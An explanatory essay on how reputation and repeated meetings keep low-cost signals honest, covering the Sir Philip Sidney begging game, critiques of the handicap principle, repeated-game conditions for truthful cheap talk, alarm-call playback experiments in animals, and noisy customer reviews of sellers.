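# How reputation keeps signals honest among agents that meet repeatedly, and what it demands of memory and recognition

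## Why a signal can be honest when lying would pay

Reputation is what others believe about an agent because of its past behaviour. It offers one answer to the old question of why receivers respond to signals when senders could gain by lying. A signal is an act or message by which a sender can change what a receiver does, such as an alarm call, a seller's description of a car, or a message from one computer program to another. Parent birds feed chicks that beg, and buyers act on what sellers tell them. This is puzzling because senders often want things that receivers would rather not give them, and many signals take almost no effort to send. We might expect senders to lie whenever they could gain by it, and receivers to learn to ignore them.

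Signalling is honest when signals track the facts well enough that receivers benefit from acting on them. Honesty in this sense doesn't require intent, so a nestling's begging can be honest even if the nestling doesn't mean to inform anyone.

### A chick, a parent and one meal

The usual simple model of the problem is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the British biologist John Maynard Smith published in 1991. Sidney was an Elizabethan poet who, as the story goes, lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water bottle to a soldier in greater need. In *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith explains that the story becomes Darwinian only if the soldier is Sidney's brother, because Sidney then has a stake in his survival.

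Biologists usually retell the game with a chick and a parent, as Rich and Zollman (2015) do in *Honesty through repeated interactions*. The chick is needy or healthy by chance. It can beg or stay silent depending on its condition, which the parent cannot see. The parent then gives or keeps food based only on whether the chick begged. Each starts with a fitness of 1 and loses some depending on what happens. The values in the last column are for illustration only.

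| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the chick is needy | 0.1 |
| a | loss to a needy chick that gets no food | 0.8 |
| b | loss to a healthy chick that gets no food | 0.3 |
| d | parent's loss from giving up the food | 0.2 |
| c | chick's loss from begging | 0 |
| r | relatedness, the weight each puts on the other's fitness | 0.5 |

Each party's payoff is its own fitness plus r times the other's. Feeding the chick reduces the parent's fitness by d and prevents the chick from losing a if it is needy or b if it is healthy. The parent therefore wants to feed a needy chick (ra is 0.4, more than d) but not a healthy one (rb is 0.15, less than d). The chick gains a or b from the food, minus rd for its stake in the parent's loss. Because rd is only 0.1, less than b, a healthy chick wants the food too. Its interests conflict with the parent's whenever b is greater than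 rd and rb is less than d.

Suppose begging is free and the two meet only once. If the parent fed every chick that begged and no chick that kept quiet, a healthy chick would gain b − rd, or 0.2, by begging. Honest begging is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Once every chick begs, begging carries no information, so the parent must decide from p alone. It does best to feed every chick if r(pa + (1 − p)b) exceeds d, and none otherwise. With the numbers in the table, feeding every chick is better only if p exceeds 0.2. Since p is 0.1, the parent ignores all begging, and the one chick in ten that badly needs food goes unfed, although the parent would have fed it had it known.

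If a healthy chick were better off leaving the food with its parent (b less than rd), the two would have no conflict, and begging could be perfectly honest even if it did the chick no harm. Maynard Smith recalled that he found this result through the algebra and saw only afterwards that it was obvious.

### The handicap principle and its correction

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the best-known answer for the case of conflict in 1975: signals such as the peacock's tail are trustworthy because they burden their bearers. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, quote a later statement of the idea: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". In the begging game, a healthy chick keeps quiet if the begging cost c is more than b − rd, and a needy chick still begs if c is less than a − rd. With the example values, any c between 0.2 and 0.7 keeps begging honest.

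Keeping begging honest by making it harmful to the chick can leave both parent and chick worse off. Suppose half of all chicks are needy and begging lowers a chick's payoff by 0.2, the smallest loss that keeps the signal honest. Knowing which chick to feed is then worth 0.025 per meal to the parent, but the parent loses 0.05 through its stake in the chick. Both would do better if the chick never begged and the parent always fed it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had reinforcement-learning programs play the game, and most settled on giving without any signal. But the results they show are for a beneficiary that is either always or never in need, so a signal could add no information.

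Honest, costly begging may also be hard for a population to evolve. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which such begging was an equilibrium and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting population evolved towards it. Populations reached a half-honest "hybrid" state more often than this in games where the begging cost was too low for full honesty. In the hybrid state, needy chicks always beg, healthy chicks sometimes do, and parents feed only some of the chicks that beg. At a begging cost of 0.05, the example values give a parent that feeds a begging chick one time in four and a healthy chick that begs four times in nine. Begging then raises the chance that the chick is needy from one in ten to one in five. However, the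 feeding rate is c/(b − rd), where c is the begging cost, so it falls to zero as begging becomes free, and the hybrid state cannot explain how a free signal would work.

The main correction to Zahavi came from Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), who pointed out in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that a healthy chick is deterred by what begging would cost a healthy chick. The cost to a needy chick plays no part in deterring it. Maynard Smith's game obscures this difference because begging has the same cost c for every chick. If begging cost a healthy chick 0.3 and a needy chick nothing, begging would be honest, and no chick that begged would bear a cost. Similarly, in their simplest model, a sender can signal any quality up to its true one for free but dies if it signals a higher one, so every sender is honest and none dies. They also proved that the cost can rise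 smoothly instead, provided that it rises steeply enough just past the sender's true quality.

In *One problem, too many solutions* (2019), Számadó, Czégel and Zachar showed that the prediction of costly begging depends on assuming that a signal's cost is unrelated to the chick's condition. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), Számadó, Zachar and colleagues proved that an honest sender's cost can take any value, even a negative one, in a broad class of games. Penn and Számadó want biologists to drop the handicap principle altogether. They read Alan Grafen's 1990 model, which won most biologists over to the principle, as one in which signallers invest efficiently, without waste. Számadó is an author of all these critical papers, but Rich and Zollman, who are outside that group, also accept the central claim and trace it to work by Peter Hurd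 in 1995.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) also tested this idea directly with people in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. They had 196 students in Budapest play a signalling game in which senders of high or low quality tried to win 1,200 forints from the receiver's decision. In the key treatments, a strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than a weak one, so lying could not pay, but it cost high-quality senders only 200 more. This difference mattered far more for honesty than the price honest senders paid. Honesty was very high even where high-quality senders earned money by sending the strong signal.

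Real begging also seems to do little physical harm to the chick. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, made one of each of 29 pairs of spotless starling nestlings beg for longer over two days on the same amount of food. They found no significant effect on any of 14 physiological markers. Begging could still do harm in other ways, such as by drawing predators to the nest. It is also unclear how honest begging is. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, found that a starling chick's posture and calls together removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about how long it had gone without food. Begging reliably separated only the extremes of hunger, so the chick, though useful for thinking about the problem, is a rather weak example of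 honest signalling.

### Cheap signals and signals that are costly to fake

A cheap signal takes little or no effort to send, whether it is true or false. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that a car gets 30 miles to the gallon when it gets 20, which takes no more effort than telling the truth.

A costly-to-fake signal burdens a dishonest sender more than an honest one. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, gives the example of speaking a local dialect fluently with the right accent. Someone who grew up with the dialect does this without effort, while an outsider may never manage it. Expense does not show that a signal is costly to fake. Cronk notes that women can spend a lot on cosmetics whether or not they have the health or youth that some of them hope to convey.

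When a signal places little burden on its sender, any deterrent to lying has to come from something other than sending it. Lachmann and colleagues use sparrows as an example. A male's black bib marks him as a strong fighter and is almost no burden to grow, but other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, likewise trace the honesty of a visual signal in a cooperative fish to its social consequences. Rivals can check a sparrow's signal by fighting him, but a peahen can't test a male's genetic quality in advance because it shows only later, in the offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expected signals to place little burden on the sender where interests coincide or receivers can verify the signal, and a greater burden elsewhere.

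### Reputation as a cost that comes later

Reputation delays the sparrow's penalty. The sender lies and gets what it wanted, but others later refuse to believe it or deal with it. In the begging game, a healthy chick does better by staying silent only if a false plea would lose it more than 0.2 in later meals. A needy chick could still beg without penalty. Rich and Zollman work out a repeated version of the game along these lines.

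A penalty of this kind has some advantages over one built into the signal. The signal's meaning can be arbitrary, like a word's, because the penalty is for making a false claim, not for producing the signal. Receivers can also choose which falsehoods to punish. A dealer who claims 10 miles to the gallon for the 20-mile car is making as false a claim as one who says 30, but the buyer is unlikely to punish the understatement. And because receivers impose the penalty, a sender cannot evolve to escape it by producing the signal with less effort.

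Receivers can, however, misread an honest signal as a lie and punish an honest sender, and harsher penalties make this mistake worse. Lachmann and colleagues also acknowledged that they had only sketched the argument and had not explained why receivers would benefit from punishing liars at all. Ceasing to believe a liar harms the receiver less than a fight would, but it can still do harm. A parent that ignores a chick with a record of false begging loses out when that chick is really starving.

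Some encounters leave no later chance to punish a lie. Lachmann and colleagues expected people to resort to costly signals in one-time dealings, on questions nobody can check, and when the gain from a lie exceeds any likely penalty. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) similarly argues that signals that leave the faker worse off overall allow credible communication in low-trust settings, where reputation cannot enforce honesty.

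*Reciprocity and Reputation* (Russell, 2016) divides reputation into three kinds, according to how news of a lie reaches the agents who will punish the liar. News of the dealer's false claim of 30 miles to the gallon can spread in all three ways.

- **Direct reputation** is what a receiver believes about a sender from its own dealings with that sender. The buyer keeps the fuel receipts for a month, does the sum, and never trusts the dealer again.
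- **Indirect reputation** is what an agent believes about another from watching it deal with third parties. A second customer was standing in the yard when the dealer made the claim, and happens to be there again when the buyer comes back with the receipts. The dealer has never lied to this customer, who walks out all the same.
- **Reported reputation** is what an agent believes about another from what others say or record about it, including gossip and ratings. The buyer posts a review, and a stranger in the next town reads it and goes to a different yard.

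The second customer learned for free what the buyer had paid to find out. Russell compares this to an animal scrounging food that another animal took the risk of finding. Russell thinks many animals can, to varying degrees, learn about each other through direct dealings or by watching, but that verbal gossip is surely unique to humans.

### A name for honesty and a name for generosity

Most research on reputation is about cooperation, meaning accepting a loss to benefit someone else, rather than about lying. Számadó, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *The language of cooperation*, call the evidence that reputation and gossip promote human cooperation overwhelming. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, observe that formal models mostly reduce reputation to a record of simple visible acts, such as donating or failing to donate.

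Honesty and cooperation overlap. A healthy chick that stays silent gives up a meal to its parent's benefit, so Rich and Zollman class its silence as altruism. In that sense, honesty against one's own interest is a form of cooperation, and results about one can be a reasonable first guess about the other. But a dealer who gives generous discounts may still lie about fuel consumption, and a miser may be scrupulously accurate. People judge such qualities separately. Giardini and colleagues cite research among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who rated their male leaders as more trustworthy than other men but not consistently as more generous.

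Keeping a record of lies also takes more information than keeping a record of donations. An observer can record a donation or a refusal just by seeing it. To record a lie, the observer needs to know both the signal and the fact it misstated, and that fact may come out much later or never. The buyer had fuel receipts to check against, but a parent bird that sees a chick's gaping beak can't check how hungry the chick is.

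## When the deceived party remembers

Direct reputation involves only the sender and the receiver, so it is the simplest case for working out when losing trust outweighs the gain from a lie.

### The basic condition

Suppose the used-car dealer supplies a taxi firm that buys one car a month. As long as the firm believes the dealer's fuel figures, it buys more readily, which is worth v to the dealer every month. In any month the dealer could claim that a car with high fuel consumption is economical and make an extra g. The firm keeps its fuel receipts, so it discovers the lie before the next sale and never believes the dealer again. Game theorists call a rule like this a grim trigger. *Repeated games, Cheap talk* (Witzel, 2010) gives the standard version, in which a player cooperates until the opponent defects, then always defects.

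Let δ be the chance, after each sale, that another will follow. A lie this month costs the dealer v next month with probability δ, v again the month after with probability δ², and so on. These expected losses add up to δv/(1 − δ), so honesty pays when

g ≤ δv/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + v).

If g is 3 and v is 1, δ must be at least 0.75. At that value the dealer makes three more sales on average, and three months without trust exactly cancel the gain from the lie. The same formula applies if further sales are certain but the dealer gives each one less weight than the one before.

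If the firm catches each lie with probability q instead of with certainty, the expected loss shrinks to qδv/(1 − δ), and δ must be at least g/(g + qv). With q at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.857, and the dealer needs to expect six more sales instead of three. A dealer who plans to lie every month until caught faces the same threshold as one who lies once.

The firm might also relent, ignoring the dealer for T rounds and then starting afresh. The dealer then loses only δv(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ). This is always less than Tv, so when g is 3 and v is 1, a punishment of three rounds or fewer cannot deter the lie, however likely the next sale is. At a δ of 0.9, the firm needs four rounds if it catches every lie and eleven if it catches only half. Relenting makes sense when the firm might have misread its receipts, and people forget old lies anyway.

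A direct cost of lying makes honesty easier to sustain. If the dealer has to spend k on forged paperwork to make the lie convincing, the net gain falls to g − k, and a smaller loss of future business is enough to deter the lie. Once k reaches g, the lie brings no net gain, so even a dealer who will never see the firm again tells the truth.

| Receiver's response to a lie | Honesty pays when | Lowest δ (g = 3, v = 1) |
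|---|---|---|
| Always finds out, never trusts again | g ≤ δv/(1 − δ) | 0.75 |
| Finds out half the time (q = 0.5), never trusts again | g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ) | 0.857 |
| Always finds out, trusts again after five rounds (T = 5) | g ≤ δv(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) | 0.834 |
| Always finds out, never trusts again, and the lie itself costs k = 1 | g − k ≤ δv/(1 − δ) | 0.667 |

The condition has to hold for the largest temptation the sender will meet. With δ at 0.9 and v at 1, future trust is worth 9, so a dealer who is honest about every ordinary car will still lie when a lie would bring in 10. A sender might build up trust just to tell one such lie.

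Honesty also depends on neither side knowing which meeting will be the last. If both know that the twelfth sale is the final one, the dealer has no reason to be honest in it, so the firm has no reason to listen. The dealer then has no trust to protect in the eleventh sale, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first.

Lachmann and colleagues left open why receivers would bother to punish liars. Here, the firm has a good reason to stop listening, because a dealer who expects the firm to ignore every figure loses nothing by making figures up. Both would earn more if the dealer reported honestly and the firm listened again, but a firm that resumes listening too readily no longer deters dealers from lying.

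### Cheap calls between monkeys

In *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (2000), Joan Silk, Elliott Kaldor and Robert Boyd used repeated meetings to explain low-cost signals in animals. Earlier work suggested that such signals could be honest if sender and receiver ranked the possible outcomes in the same order, or if both had enough to gain by coordinating. In the model Silk and her colleagues built, sender and receiver have conflicting interests and gain nothing by coordinating, but low-cost signals can still evolve if the same individuals keep meeting.

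Rich and Zollman point out that the model assumes each party learns afterwards whether the other behaved well. This is reasonable for some monkey calls. When a high-ranking female approaches a mother and grunts, the mother soon finds out whether the visit is friendly. If a friendly visit is worth 1 to the high-ranking female, and a surprise attack would gain her an extra 3, she should grunt honestly whenever she can expect at least three more visits. Females that live in the same group for years can expect many more than that.

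Silk and her colleagues' real example was rhesus macaques. They reported that females use honest calls that take little effort to ease encounters in which their interests conflict. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) gives a fuller account of such calls, in wild baboons in Botswana. It describes 2,698 occasions on which a female approached a lower-ranking one. The approaching female grunted in 23% of them. Of the 17 females that could be compared, 15 had friendly contact more often after grunting than after approaching silently, and 14 drove the other female away less often when they grunted.

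They also tested the effect of grunts after fights. After a dominant female had threatened a subordinate, they waited and then played the subordinate a recording of the dominant's scream, which can mean that the dominant is about to take out her anger on someone weaker. Among 15 pairs, the subordinate looked towards the loudspeaker for less time if the dominant had grunted to her since the fight. She then responded much as she did when the two had not interacted for at least 90 minutes. Coming close without grunting did not have this effect.

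So subordinates do rely on grunts, which take almost no effort to make, but reputation may not be what keeps the grunts honest. Cheney and Seyfarth suggest that a dominant female may grunt simply because she is in a friendly mood and wants to get at the other's infant. If she cannot easily grunt in a hostile mood, she needs no deterrent. A test would be whether subordinates stop trusting a female who grunts and then attacks, but neither the observations nor the playbacks included such a female.

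### When the receiver can only guess

A bad outcome often has more than one explanation. In *Self-Interested Agents Can Bootstrap Symbolic Communication If They Punish Cheaters*, Wang and Steels simulated ten agents who had to invent a shared vocabulary while some of them lied. In each game, a signaller told a receiver which of two objects hid a prize. If the signaller was honest and the receiver found the prize, each earned 0.6. If the signaller lied and the receiver believed it, the signaller earned 1 and the receiver earned nothing. If the receiver detected the lie, these payoffs were reversed.

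A receiver that earned nothing could not tell whether the signaller had lied or it had misunderstood the word, because it never learned what the signaller had meant. Each agent recorded every other agent as either trusted or not trusted, and a receiver that earned nothing switched its record of the signaller. This crude rule was enough for all ten agents to agree on names for ten objects after about 5,000 games. When receivers believed every signal, the agents never reached agreement. One agent that always lied did little harm, but three made agreement unstable and much harder to reach.

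Although the agents shared a vocabulary, roughly half of their relationships at any time were mutually deceitful. The vocabulary survived partly because there were only two objects, so a receiver who expected a lie could pick the other one. With fifty objects, recognizing a lie would rule out only one of them.

### When the parent never sees the lie

A parent bird is worse off than these agents, since it may never get a hint that a particular plea was false. Rich and Zollman therefore had the parent track how often the chick begs, which it can see. They call this frequency the chick's reputation.

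In this version of the begging game, a, b and r are still 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The chick is now needy at 40% of meals (p = 0.4), the parent loses 0.3 (d) by giving up the food, and the chick loses 0.05 (c) by begging. A healthy chick gains b − rd, or 0.15, from being fed, so in a single meeting begging is honest only if the chick loses at least 0.15 by doing it, three times what it actually loses. A parent that cannot trust begging does best never to feed the chick, because the chick's average need is too low to justify feeding it without knowing whether it is needy.

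Now suppose the two meet at many meals. The chick begs with probability y when it is needy and z when it is healthy, so it begs at a fraction F = py + (1 − p)z of meals. The parent sets a limit x. If F is at most x, the parent feeds the chick whenever it begs. Otherwise, the parent ignores the chick.

The limit rations the chick's pleas, because going over it means losing every meal. After subtracting what the chick loses by begging and its stake in the parent's loss, a plea is worth 0.6 to it when it is needy and only 0.1 when it is healthy. It therefore uses its pleas first for when it is needy, and any left over for when it is healthy. If x is below p, the chick sets y to x/p and z to zero. If x is p or more, it sets y to 1 and z to (x − p)/(1 − p).

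If a parent tolerates begging at exactly 40% of meals, the chick is therefore completely honest, begging whenever it is needy and never otherwise. This works even though begging harms the chick far too little to keep it honest in a single meeting. The parent doesn't need to detect lies, because a chick that begs when it isn't needy must give up begging at a meal when it is.

The parent must also do better by heeding the chick than by ignoring it. The parent gains ra − d, or 0.1, by feeding a needy chick and loses d − rb, or 0.15, by feeding a healthy one. Rich and Zollman's condition is that y/z must be at least (1 − p)(d − rb)/[p(ra − d)]. With these values, if a needy chick always begs (y = 1), heeding is better than ignoring until the healthy chick begs about 44% of the time, when begging occurs at two-thirds of all meals.

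| Parent's limit x | Begging when needy (y) | Begging when healthy (z) | Parent's gain per meal over ignoring the chick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 17% | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 33% | 0.01 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 44% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 67% | −0.02 |

Rich and Zollman also compare responding to the chick's begging with feeding the chick at every meal. Always feeding it can be better when a strict limit keeps needy chicks quiet, but it never is with these values.

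The result shows that full honesty is possible, but nothing in the model makes it likely. Any limit up to two-thirds gives an equilibrium, including ones so strict that a needy chick often keeps quiet and goes hungry. A limit of 0.4 is best for the parent only because the chick is needy at 40% of meals, and the parent would have to know that rate. If a cold week makes the chick needy at 60% of meals, an honest chick will exceed that limit and the parent will stop feeding it when it most needs food.

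The threat to ignore the chick is also weaker than it looks. A parent with a limit of 0.4 is supposed to stop feeding a chick that begs at half of all meals, but the parent would still gain 0.025 per meal by continuing to feed it. The limit can still be part of an equilibrium, because the parent never has to carry out the threat against a chick that stays within the limit. The parent could have a reason to carry it out if a chick that broke the limit went on to beg at every meal. The parent would then learn nothing from the begging and would do better to ignore it.

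### How many meals does it take?

In the model, the parent knows F, but a real parent has to estimate it from a limited number of meals, and that estimate will vary by chance. An honest chick that is needy 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of begging at five or more of its next ten meals, so a parent that strictly enforced the limit over ten meals would punish it that often.

The parent could allow some slack. If it tolerates six pleas in ten meals, an honest chick exceeds the limit only about 5% of the time. But a chick that can keep count will add about two false pleas every ten meals. The parent then keeps roughly a quarter of what it would gain from full honesty.

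Watching for longer helps, but small-scale lying takes a long time to detect. Suppose the parent wants to mistake an honest chick for a dishonest one no more than 5% of the time and to catch a dishonest one 80% of the time. By the usual statistical approximation, it needs about 20 meals to tell a chick that begs at 40% of meals from one that begs at two-thirds of them, and about 150 to tell 40% from 50%. Parent birds may bring food dozens of times a day, so they might be able to observe 150 meals. A taxi firm that buys one car a month would need more than twelve years to make that many purchases.

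This delay matters because the limit doesn't deter a chick that will leave the nest before the parent has counted enough meals to enforce it. Rich and Zollman's model has no δ and no final meal, so it leaves this problem out.

### Playback experiments with unreliable callers

Rich and Zollman note that their model is hard to test by watching undisturbed animals. If reputation works, chicks stay within the limit and parents never punish them. A researcher would have to make a chick seem to beg too much, but most experiments on begging have stayed within the range that parents normally hear. The nearest evidence comes from playback experiments on alarm calls. Researchers play recorded calls to wild animals through a loudspeaker, which lets them give a caller a bad reputation it didn't earn.

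*When ground squirrels cry badger*, by Milius, describes how James Hare and Brent Atkins tested whether Richardson's ground squirrels, which live in colonies and share burrows, learn which callers are reliable. The researchers played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another squirrel's calls with no badger. By the tenth false alarm, the colony no longer reacted to the second caller as it would to a real threat. It still reacted strongly to the first caller, even when the badger was no longer there.

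The squirrels might have grown bored with a repeated sound, but Cheney and Seyfarth's earlier experiments help to rule out that explanation for vervet monkeys. They repeatedly played a vervet another individual's leopard alarm when there was no leopard, and she soon stopped responding. When they then played her the same individual's eagle alarm, she responded as strongly as if someone had seen an eagle. But a vervet who had learned to ignore one individual's long trill, which warns of a rival group, also ignored that individual's "chutter", which sounds different but gives the same warning. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets compare calls by meaning as well as by sound. Vervets therefore seem to distrust an individual only about the subject of its false alarms.

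Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, tested eight Western Australian magpies, each from a different group. Each bird heard eight alarm calls from one group member while a rubber snake moved in the grass, and eight from another member with the snake hidden. With the snake in view, the share of time that birds spent on the lookout did not fall significantly (72% after the first call, 56% after the eighth). With no snake in view, it fell from 59% to 9%. Ten minutes later the researchers played one call from each caller without the snake, and the magpies were more watchful after the call they had previously heard with it. But they had heard only one recording of each caller, repeated, so they may have learned which recording to ignore instead of which bird. Silvestri and colleagues say further research is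 needed to settle this.

Rhesus macaques also appear in lists of animals that discount unreliable callers, based on a 1996 study by Harold Gouzoules and colleagues, *Skeptical Responding in Rhesus Monkeys*.

Yellow-bellied marmots, by contrast, ate less and looked around more after calls from an unreliable caller than after calls from a reliable one. *The Evolution, Function, and Meaning of Marmot Alarm Communication* (Blumstein 2007) describes an experiment in which marmots heard ten minutes of rapid calls from one individual beside a stuffed badger and from another, the unreliable caller, beside a badger hidden under a tarpaulin. The researchers then measured how long each marmot kept eating a handful of bait when it heard each caller. The evidence is thin (p = 0.066), although the researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 0.1 because they wanted to disturb as few animals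 as possible. In a second experiment, degraded calls also made marmots more watchful.

Blumstein's explanation is that a marmot that can't rely on a warning checks for danger itself. This is sensible for the listener, but it weakens the deterrent against lying. Losing credibility punishes a liar only if listeners then respond in a way that is worse for the liar. A marmot that wanted its neighbours to stop eating would benefit from being known as unreliable, because they would stop to check for danger themselves.

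In a study of wild tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina, low-ranking monkeys gave false predator alarms near food that dominant monkeys controlled, and could grab some when the others fled. When competing for food, listeners fled from alarms less often than at other times but looked around about as often. Looking around let them watch for a real predator without giving the caller a chance to take their food.

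Wild tufted capuchins seem to discount false alarms without keeping a record of each caller. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) found hardly any acoustic difference between false and genuine alarms. When they played false alarms away from contested food, listeners responded as often as they did to genuine ones. Capuchins therefore seem to judge an alarm by the situation and to distrust every caller near contested food. This rule protects listeners, but it gives no individual a reason to be honest, because an honest caller fares no better at the food than a liar. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt leave open whether capuchins distrust these alarms in particular or just ignore most signals while competing for food.

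Siberian jays use another shortcut. According to *Who do you trust?* (2021), a jay judges a caller's reliability by their social relationship. If it had to learn each caller's record by experience, it would suffer the consequences of every false alarm along the way.

The squirrel, magpie and marmot experiments used recordings as the unreliable callers. They tested whether listeners adjust to a caller's past reliability, but they couldn't test whether callers give fewer false alarms because listeners remember, since a recording can't change its behaviour. Many natural false alarms may also not be attempts to deceive. Blumstein suggests that inexperience and stress make some callers unreliable, and found more stress hormones in female marmots' droppings on days when they called than on days when they didn't. Losing listeners' trust would do little to stop a caller that raises false alarms because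 it is young or frightened.

### Meerkats and cuckoos

Some animals, most famously meerkats, can recognise callers without using this to judge their alarms. *A simple test of vocal individual recognition in wild meerkats* (Townsend, Allen and Manser, 2011) used recordings to make one meerkat seem to be in two places at once. Listeners reacted more strongly to this than to a physically possible arrangement, so they evidently recognised the voice. But Rich and Zollman cite a 2007 study by Schibler and Manser, *The irrelevance of individual discrimination in meerkat alarm calls*, as evidence that not every species takes a caller's record into account.

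The likely reason is that a meerkat that ignores a true alarm may die, while one that heeds a false alarm loses a few moments of foraging. Pollard (2011) observes in *Making the most of alarm signals* that the benefit of telling individuals apart is much less obvious for alarms than for contact calls or territorial marks. Meerkats do discriminate when less is at stake. Rauber and Manser (2018) found that foraging meerkats' reliance on a sentinel, a group member keeping watch, depended mainly on the sentinel's experience and less on its age or rank.

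The common cuckoo is a more direct problem for Rich and Zollman's model, because it involves begging. A cuckoo chick grows up alone in a reed warbler's nest and gets as much food as a whole reed warbler brood. It has only one mouth to show, and makes up for this by calling much faster than a single reed warbler chick. If reed warblers ignored chicks that begged too often, the cuckoo should starve. Rich and Zollman acknowledge the case and accept that reputation won't explain honesty everywhere.

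But the cuckoo example may show only that reed warblers don't keep track of each chick separately. When researchers played the calls of one extra reed warbler chick beside a normal brood, the parents brought no more food, but they did bring more when the calls came from a cuckoo or a whole extra brood. A cuckoo's rapid calling may therefore sound to them like many hungry chicks, none of which is begging too much.

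## When lies are hard to prove or trust is worth exploiting

The taxi firm's fuel receipts show whether the dealer lied, but most claims leave weaker evidence. A sound car can break down in its first month and a bad one can run for years, so a buyer who sees only how the car turned out will sometimes blame an honest dealer and sometimes let a dishonest one off.

### What false accusations cost

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, calculated the damage for a seller whose customers leave unreliable reviews. In their example, applied here to the car dealer, the dealer offers one car each round at a fixed price to a new customer, who can read all earlier claims and reviews. These customers together behave like one customer with a perfect memory who thinks only about the current purchase. One car in three is good. A customer gains 1 by buying a good car and loses 1 by buying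 a bad one, and the dealer gains 1 from any sale. After each sale the customer posts a review, which gives the car's true quality with probability s.

Suppose customers stop believing the dealer for a while after every bad review. A false claim earns the dealer 1 and leads to a bad review with probability s, so the lost sales must be worth at least 1/s to deter it. But an honest dealer who praises a good car also gets a bad review with probability 1 − s, and then loses the same 1/s. The dealer's average earnings per round are therefore

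(1/3)[1 − (1 − s)/s] = (2s − 1)/(3s).

| Accuracy of reviews (s) | Loss needed after a bad review | Honest dealer's average earnings per round | Lowest δ that can sustain honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

When reviews are right 80% of the time, an honest dealer earns a quarter less than with perfect reviews. Customers lose just as much, because they turn down good cars while ignoring the dealer.

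Best and Quigley explain why customers can't filter out the noise by waiting for several bad reviews before they punish the dealer when everyone can see the full record. If the dealer could get one more bad review without being punished, the dealer would lie about the next bad car. The next customer would work this out from the record and not buy. A claim is believable only if the dealer would lose at least 1/s from a bad review at that moment, so an honest dealer keeps being punished for customers' mistakes.

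As with the taxi firm, both sides would also gain by calling off the punishment, which here is ignoring a liar. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) looked for arrangements that sender and receiver would never both want to abandon midway, assuming that every lie is discovered. None of these gives the receiver anything close to the full benefit of the sender's information. The efficient ones are compromises, such as one in which the sender always tells the truth and the receiver sometimes does what the sender wants instead of what suits the receiver best. If the sender lies, the receiver keeps listening but sometimes picks the action the sender likes least. On this account, a minister who wants frank advice from a bureaucrat would sometimes have to do what the bureaucrat prefers.

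### Judging many statements at once

To deal with noisy reviews, Best and Quigley propose a platform that collects them and shows customers only an overall rating, good or bad. The platform counts bad reviews over a long run of sales. If the count stays below a limit, the dealer keeps the good rating for another run. Otherwise the rating turns bad for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the dealer's claims.

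Judging dealers over more sales can protect honest ones while allowing a smaller share of lies. Suppose reviews are right 90% of the time. An honest dealer then gets about 10 bad reviews per 100 sales and has only about a 0.2% chance of reaching a limit of 20. But a dishonest dealer could make about 12 false claims per 100 sales before expecting to reach that limit. Over 10,000 sales, a limit of 1,100 bad reviews is at least as safe for an honest dealer, and a dishonest one could make only about 125 false claims, or just over 1% of sales, before expecting to reach it.

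This works only if the platform hides the details behind the rating. A dealer who nears the end of a run with few bad reviews can lie freely, and a customer who knew that wouldn't buy. A customer who sees only the rating has to go by how truthful the dealer is on average. A taxi firm that buys every month could run such a test without a platform, because it can accept an occasional bad purchase for the sake of later ones.

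Keeping count of what a sender says can help even if nobody checks the statements against the facts. In 2002 a US financial industry body, the National Association of Securities Dealers, made brokerages disclose how many of their recommendations were to buy. According to research that Best and Quigley cite, "buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 42%, and share prices responded more strongly to those that remained. Other reforms of analysts' research came in at about the same time, so the rule may not account for the whole change.

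The parent bird that limits begging also counts signals, but it stops feeding a chick altogether once the chick exceeds the limit. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) analyses a gentler rule. The receiver gives each message a quota for a long block of rounds, and treats any message beyond its quota as a different message whose quota isn't yet full. If an adviser's quota is 40 "buy" recommendations in 100, the investor reads the 41st as "don't buy". An adviser who happens to see more than 40 good shares loses only the surplus recommendations, which are a small fraction of the total in a long block.

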